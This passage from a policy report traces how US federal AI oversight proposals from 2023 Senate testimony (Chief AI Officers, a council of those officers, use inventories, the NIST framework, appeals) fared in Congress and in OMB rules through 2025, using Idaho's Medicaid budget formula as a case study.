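Low pay is part of the explanation. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) recommends setting federal salaries by occupation and in line with the market. But universities also tend to pay less than technology companies, and by Ho's figures they attracted more than 14 times as many new AI PhDs as the government did. The National Security Commission on AI thought the work itself mattered too, finding that technical people often believed, with good reason, that they could not do meaningful work in government. Ho's student had been willing to try working there but left because of the equipment.

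Hiring rules keep some people out of government before salary or equipment matters. Brookings lists slow recruitment, long waits for security clearance and procedures that outsiders struggle to understand. A witness at a Senate hearing in January 2024 warned that even with direct hire, agencies would need a separate hiring process for each vacancy, MeriTalk reported. OPM now urges agencies to choose from shared pools of candidates who have already passed an assessment. Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, argued at the January hearing that recruitment was only half the answer and that Congress should also reduce the burdens on agencies' existing staff.

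Agencies may also have asked for too few specialists. An agency that has not worked out what skills it needs will not advertise for them, even if many qualified people want the job. When OPM reviewed 24 agencies in 2024, only six included AI in their workforce planning. Ten were working on it, five had not addressed it and three did not include it.

None of this evidence comes from asking people why they refused or left federal AI jobs, so any ranking of the causes is uncertain. Hiring rules and poor planning probably explain more of the shortage before 2025 than pay does, because they limited the number of jobs available at any salary. The shortage existed before the cuts, so job security cannot explain it, but job security has probably become a larger problem since. Government could once offer specialists a stable career in return for lower pay, but Tech Force posts last only two years.

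## The oversight measures they proposed and what became of them

Agencies that hire specialists still have to decide which systems to check and who answers for the results. Five of Parker's recommendations deal with this, and they fit together as a chain:

1. An agency lists each of its uses of AI in its inventory.
2. It assesses the risks of each use under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework.
3. It publishes a strategy for using AI responsibly and updates it regularly, for example every three years.
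4. A Chief AI Officer oversees the strategy and coordinates how the agency designs, buys and uses AI.
5. A council of these officers, led jointly by OMB and the National AI Initiative Office, develops guidance, helps agencies apply it and oversees the inventories.

The NIST framework is voluntary, but Parker wanted Congress to make federal agencies use it. It describes four kinds of work: assigning responsibility for AI risks, working out what a system is for and whom it could affect, measuring how well it performs, and acting on the most serious risks. Parker also wanted stricter rules for uses with more than minor risks, but left those rules to OMB's guidance.

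### Why Parker wanted a council

Parker wanted a new council to lead agencies in their use of AI, because neither the National AI Initiative Office nor the General Services Administration's AI center had that job. OMB and OSTP would lead the council jointly, combining OMB's authority over agencies with OSTP's technical knowledge and contacts, and the Chief AI Officers would explain what their agencies needed. Parker also wanted the council to search the inventories for common tasks and pick out dozens of processes that AI could transform.

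The plan relied on an office that still had no director. Parker told Senator Hassan that having one in place was imperative, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *Hassan questions artificial intelligence leaders on the government's role* (2023). With no director in that office, OMB would probably have run the council alone.

Ho's written testimony also called for Chief AI Officers. His model was the Evidence Act, a 2018 law that made agencies appoint senior officials for data and for evaluating programs. He paired this with modular contracting, in which an agency divides a large project into parts so that it can test one before paying for the next and replace any that fails. Ho said that the Department of Defense had shown this could work, and that it would make AI systems easier to assess and audit. He did not say who should carry out the audits or what auditors should be allowed to see.

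### Two examples: a forest map and a care budget

Mapping forests, one of the uses Parker listed, would pass through these oversight steps easily. The agency would enter the system in its inventory, and the risk assessment would show that the maps were not used to decide anyone's rights or benefits. The main question would be accuracy, including whether the system worked equally well in different regions. The Chief AI Officer might ask for a comparison with ground surveys, and the council could share the results with other agencies that map land.

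Idaho's Medicaid program, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, used a formula to set yearly care budgets for people with developmental disabilities. According to *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023), some budgets fell by more than 30 percent in 2012, and one man's dropped from $52,000 to $34,000. When Eppink asked how the state had calculated the cuts, its lawyers called the system a trade secret. A court order revealed that it was a set of formulas in an Excel spreadsheet.

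Parker's chain would have missed this system at the first step. A state ran it, and her proposals covered federal agencies, although Medicaid is partly federal money. But suppose a federal agency had used the same formula. The inventory would have revealed that it existed, which Idaho had never told the people affected. A proper risk assessment should then have caught several faults:

- More than two thirds of the records behind the formula were wrong, incomplete, implausible or inconsistent with the agency's other data.
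- The data underrepresented one of the state's most populous regions.
- Staff had made up the questions in one of the two assessments and never validated them.
- The formula would never produce an adequate budget for about 15 percent of people, the court found.

A Chief AI Officer would also have given Congress or a court someone to question. In Idaho, each official who testified said that a different official could explain the cuts.

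But none of these measures would have given the man with the $34,000 budget an explanation for the cut or a way to challenge it. The NIST framework includes appeals among its suggested practices but creates no legal right to appeal. Idaho had an appeal process, and staff who reviewed the automated budgets raised more than 60 percent of them. The court still found the system unconstitutional, partly because the state gave no reasons for the cuts and had no written criteria for increasing a budget.

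### Explanations, appeals and trade secrets

Eppink wanted agencies to involve the people affected from the start, because he had repeatedly missed problems that his clients faced every day. He asked for notice, human review, a way to opt out, outside audits and a right to sue. He also wanted the federal Medicaid agency to write and enforce rules for automated systems in the program. He did not want to rely on the courts because his own lawsuit had required more than $40,000 in expert fees and 2,000 hours of legal work just to reach a settlement, and was still going on 11 years after it began.

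Ho answered some of these points in November 2023, when he, Pahlka and several colleagues commented on OMB's draft rules for agencies. Their letter, submitted by Stanford RegLab (2023), supported openness but opposed requiring the same opt-outs and appeals for every use of AI. They argued that existing appeals should cover decisions made with AI, and that a tool that reads scanned documents should not need the same safeguards as one that decides a claim. Ho (2023), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, gave a House subcommittee the example of the Postal Service, which uses AI to read handwritten zip codes. Letting people opt out would mean hiring thousands of employees to read digits. He added that people make mistakes too, and that 44 percent of food assistance denials are inaccurate.

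These arguments would not exempt the Idaho formula, which set the amount of a person's benefits. The two men disagreed more about how to find errors. Ho and his co-signers cited research showing that individual appeals are poor at correcting program-wide faults. They preferred to compare decisions made with AI against a representative sample made without it. Such a test might have exposed the Idaho formula's faults years earlier, but only if the state had chosen to run it. The faults came to light because people who had lost money went to court.

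The Stanford RegLab letter and Eppink also differed on who should have access to a system's technical details. The letter suggested that vendors might give agencies their source code, training data and other technical material, while Eppink wanted the people affected to have the same information as the government. Idaho already had its own formulas and kept them from claimants, so giving agencies access would not have solved the problem. Even a right of access can have drawbacks. When Eppink's clients sought the manual for a new assessment, which its publisher sold online for $130, the publisher withdrew the assessment from Idaho before the court could rule.

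### Surveillance and censorship

Paul objected to the government's aims. In his opening remarks, quoted by WUKY (2023), he said AI would make it easier for the government to "surveil and censor your protected speech" and harder for anyone to notice. The Office of Senator Rand Paul cited as an example agencies that had funded automated tools to detect disinformation about COVID-19.

Siegel based a similar warning on his military service in Afghanistan, where he had watched US forces build large databases while failing to reach their goals. *Black-Boxing Democracy*, adapted from his testimony and published in The American Mind, argued that officials had handed political judgments to machines. It also claimed that the government's main use of AI had been to censor information. The inventories list mostly scientific and administrative uses, so they do not support that claim. But they exclude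 defense and national security systems, so they cannot show how much surveillance takes place.

A Chief AI Officer is a weak check on this danger because the head of the agency chooses the officer. If the agency's leaders want to monitor lawful speech, the officer may help them do it accurately. Parker wrote that AI in government could bring many benefits if agencies upheld privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, but her written testimony did not explain what would happen if leaders ignored that condition. Ho and his co-signers suggested letting outside experts sit on agencies' AI boards, which would bring in other views, though the agency would still choose the experts.

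### Whether more requirements help

Jennifer Pahlka raised a different problem at the committee's January 2024 hearing. In *Jennifer Pahlka on harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience* (2024), she welcomed the committee's attention to how government responds to AI. The law firm Akin Gump summarized the hearing's argument for "enablement", which strengthens the workforce and reduces its burdens, over "mandate and control", which adds rules and processes. Under the second approach, agencies might subject low-risk tools to excessive bureaucracy.

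Ho largely agreed. He and Pahlka had already warned in the Stanford RegLab letter that officials would seldom use their power to exempt harmless tools, because granting an exemption could get them into trouble. They pointed to outdated software on GPS satellites, which they said resulted from officials mistaking a passing example in policy guidance for a requirement. Both still supported Chief AI Officers, if the officers had money, staff and authority. In his House testimony, Ho counted some 150 requirements in President Biden's AI order and asked Congress to fund the agencies that had to meet them.

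The Idaho case shows a limit of Pahlka's argument. More skilled staff might have built a better formula, but they would not have stopped the state from fighting to keep information from claimants.

### Bills in Congress

Peters introduced the AI LEAD Act on 13 July 2023, eight weeks after the hearing. U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2023) would have required every agency to name a Chief AI Officer and write an AI strategy. The officers of the 24 largest agencies would have sat on a council chaired by OMB. The members would have nominated a co-chair, so the National AI Initiative Office would not have had the place Parker wanted for it. The bill would also have required plans for managing risk, but it would not have made the NIST framework compulsory.

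The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 2 on 26 July, MeriTalk reported. Paul feared the new officers would be "the same people who think it's OK to take down constitutionally protected speech", according to The Washington Times (2023). He proposed reconsidering the posts after two years and training the officers each year on the risks of censorship and surveillance. His amendment failed, though Peters was open to the training and had already agreed to shorten the law's duration from ten years to just over five.

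The committee did not formally report the bill to the full Senate until September 2024 (U.S. Congress, *S. 2293*, 2024). Representatives Gerry Connolly and Andrew Garbarino introduced a House version, according to MeriTalk, but neither bill became law.

A second bill, S. 4495, came closer to Ho's ideas on purchasing. *Senate Report 118-291* describes its requirements to test for risks before, during and after a purchase, and its provisions for Chief AI Officers and pilot programs to buy commercial technology faster. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's draft also included a council of these officers. Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner separately proposed a Federal AI Risk Management Act to make agencies use the NIST framework, as Parker had asked. Both bills lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

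The timing of the AI LEAD Act does not show that the witnesses inspired it, because the National AI Advisory Committee, on which Ho sat, had already recommended Chief AI Officers, and the Trustworthy AI Order had required a responsible official in each agency since 2020. The bill's wording is better evidence. Parker wanted the council to help agencies build "efficient, common, and shared approaches to key processes" that improve services, and the bill gave the council almost the same task in the same words. The drafters may have borrowed the phrase from her testimony, or they and Parker may have taken it from an earlier document.

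### The rules of 2023 and 2024

The White House acted faster than Congress. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required agencies to name Chief AI Officers and created a council with OMB's director as chair and OSTP's director as vice chair. This was close to Parker's design. OMB published draft rules within days and issued the final version, memo M-24-10, in March 2024. OMB encouraged agencies to use the NIST framework but did not require it. Instead, it set its own minimum practices for AI that could affect people's rights or safety, including testing, notice to people harmed by a decision and a way to appeal. OMB later issued M-24-18, a memo on buying AI.

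OMB had announced its guidance 12 days before the hearing, so the testimony did not prompt the guidance, though it may have influenced the details. The Stanford RegLab letter cited both Ho's and Parker's testimony in support of Chief AI Officers, but that shows only that its signers saw the connection. Ho's group also asked OMB to apply the strictest rules to fewer systems. The draft presumed that AI affected rights if it could "meaningfully influence" certain decisions. Ho's group proposed replacing "meaningfully" with "substantially", and the final memo used "significantly". Many others commented on the draft, so the change cannot be credited to the letter alone.

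### How agencies carried out the 2024 rules

Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) checked the results in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*. Ho, one of the six authors, was helping to evaluate a post he had recommended. The team searched public sources on 266 agencies up to 20 October 2024, scored agencies' compliance plans against 18 criteria, examined budget requests and interviewed some of the officers anonymously.

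Eighty agencies, or 30 percent, had publicly named a Chief AI Officer, including 33 of the 35 largest. The true number was probably higher, since an agency could tell OMB without telling the public. Of the 80 officers, 71 also held another senior post, most often chief information officer. Parker had allowed for this, although she stressed that the job needed different expertise. Only the Department of Justice had brought in someone from outside government, a professor of computer science. One officer told the team that too few members of the council knew much about AI.

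Compliance plans were more widespread. Thirty of the 35 largest agencies (86 percent) had published a plan or a statement that they did not use AI covered by the memo. Wang and colleagues compare this with the 12 percent that had published Agency AI Plans under the 2019 order, but that figure includes many small regulators, so the 15 cabinet departments give a fairer comparison. Only three had posted the earlier plans by 18 months after the due date, while all 15 posted the new ones within weeks of the deadline.

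The plans were less detailed than these figures suggest. Of the 42 agencies that wrote plans, 25 had guidance on generative AI, but only nine explained how they applied safeguards to it. Twenty-eight reported barriers to using AI responsibly, and the Department of Commerce called AI governance "broadly unfunded". Outside the Department of Defense, agencies asked for an average of $270,000 to run their Chief AI Officer's office.

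Wang and colleagues warned of "compliance theater", in which agencies follow the rules on paper but the officers provide little real leadership. That supports part of Pahlka's argument. But the same agencies complied far more often than they had before, so clear deadlines and White House pressure seem to produce documents. The study did not measure whether the rules made any AI system safer or helped anyone win an appeal.

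### The rules since 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in April OMB replaced both memos with M-25-21, which covers agencies' use of AI, and M-25-22, which covers purchasing. Most of the structure survived, as the table shows.

| Proposal | Rules in 2024 | Rules from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officers | Required | Required |
| Council of officers | OMB as chair, OSTP as vice chair | OMB as chair |
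| Public AI strategies | Required of the largest agencies | Required of the largest agencies |
| NIST framework | Encouraged | Not compulsory |
| Contracts that allow testing | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further on the council, calling for it to become the main place where agencies coordinate their adoption of AI. Parker was then second in command at OSTP, so any influence she had on these policies may have come through her job rather than her testimony two years earlier.

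Parker's hope for a single coordinating body has been only partly fulfilled. In September 2025, the Government Accountability Office's report GAO-25-107933 counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten groups that oversaw or advised on them. The report listed the requirements but did not measure how well agencies met them.

Safeguards for individuals changed more than the management structure did. M-25-21 kept testing, human oversight and appeals for "high-impact" AI, but no longer required agencies to notify people harmed by a decision or offer them an opt-out. Its narrower "principal basis" test for high-impact AI uses the phrase Ho and his co-signers had recommended in 2023. Under this test, agencies don't have to apply strict rules to minor tools, as the group wanted, but they can also argue that a system that strongly influences an official's decision falls outside the rules.

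Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the required safeguards to high-impact systems, but most entries for these systems in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the information needed to show whether the agencies had done so. Because the AI LEAD Act failed, the officers and their council depend on a memo that a later administration can withdraw. The memo also applies only to federal agencies, so it gives no notice, explanation or appeal to a Medicaid recipient whose state uses a formula to cut their care budget.
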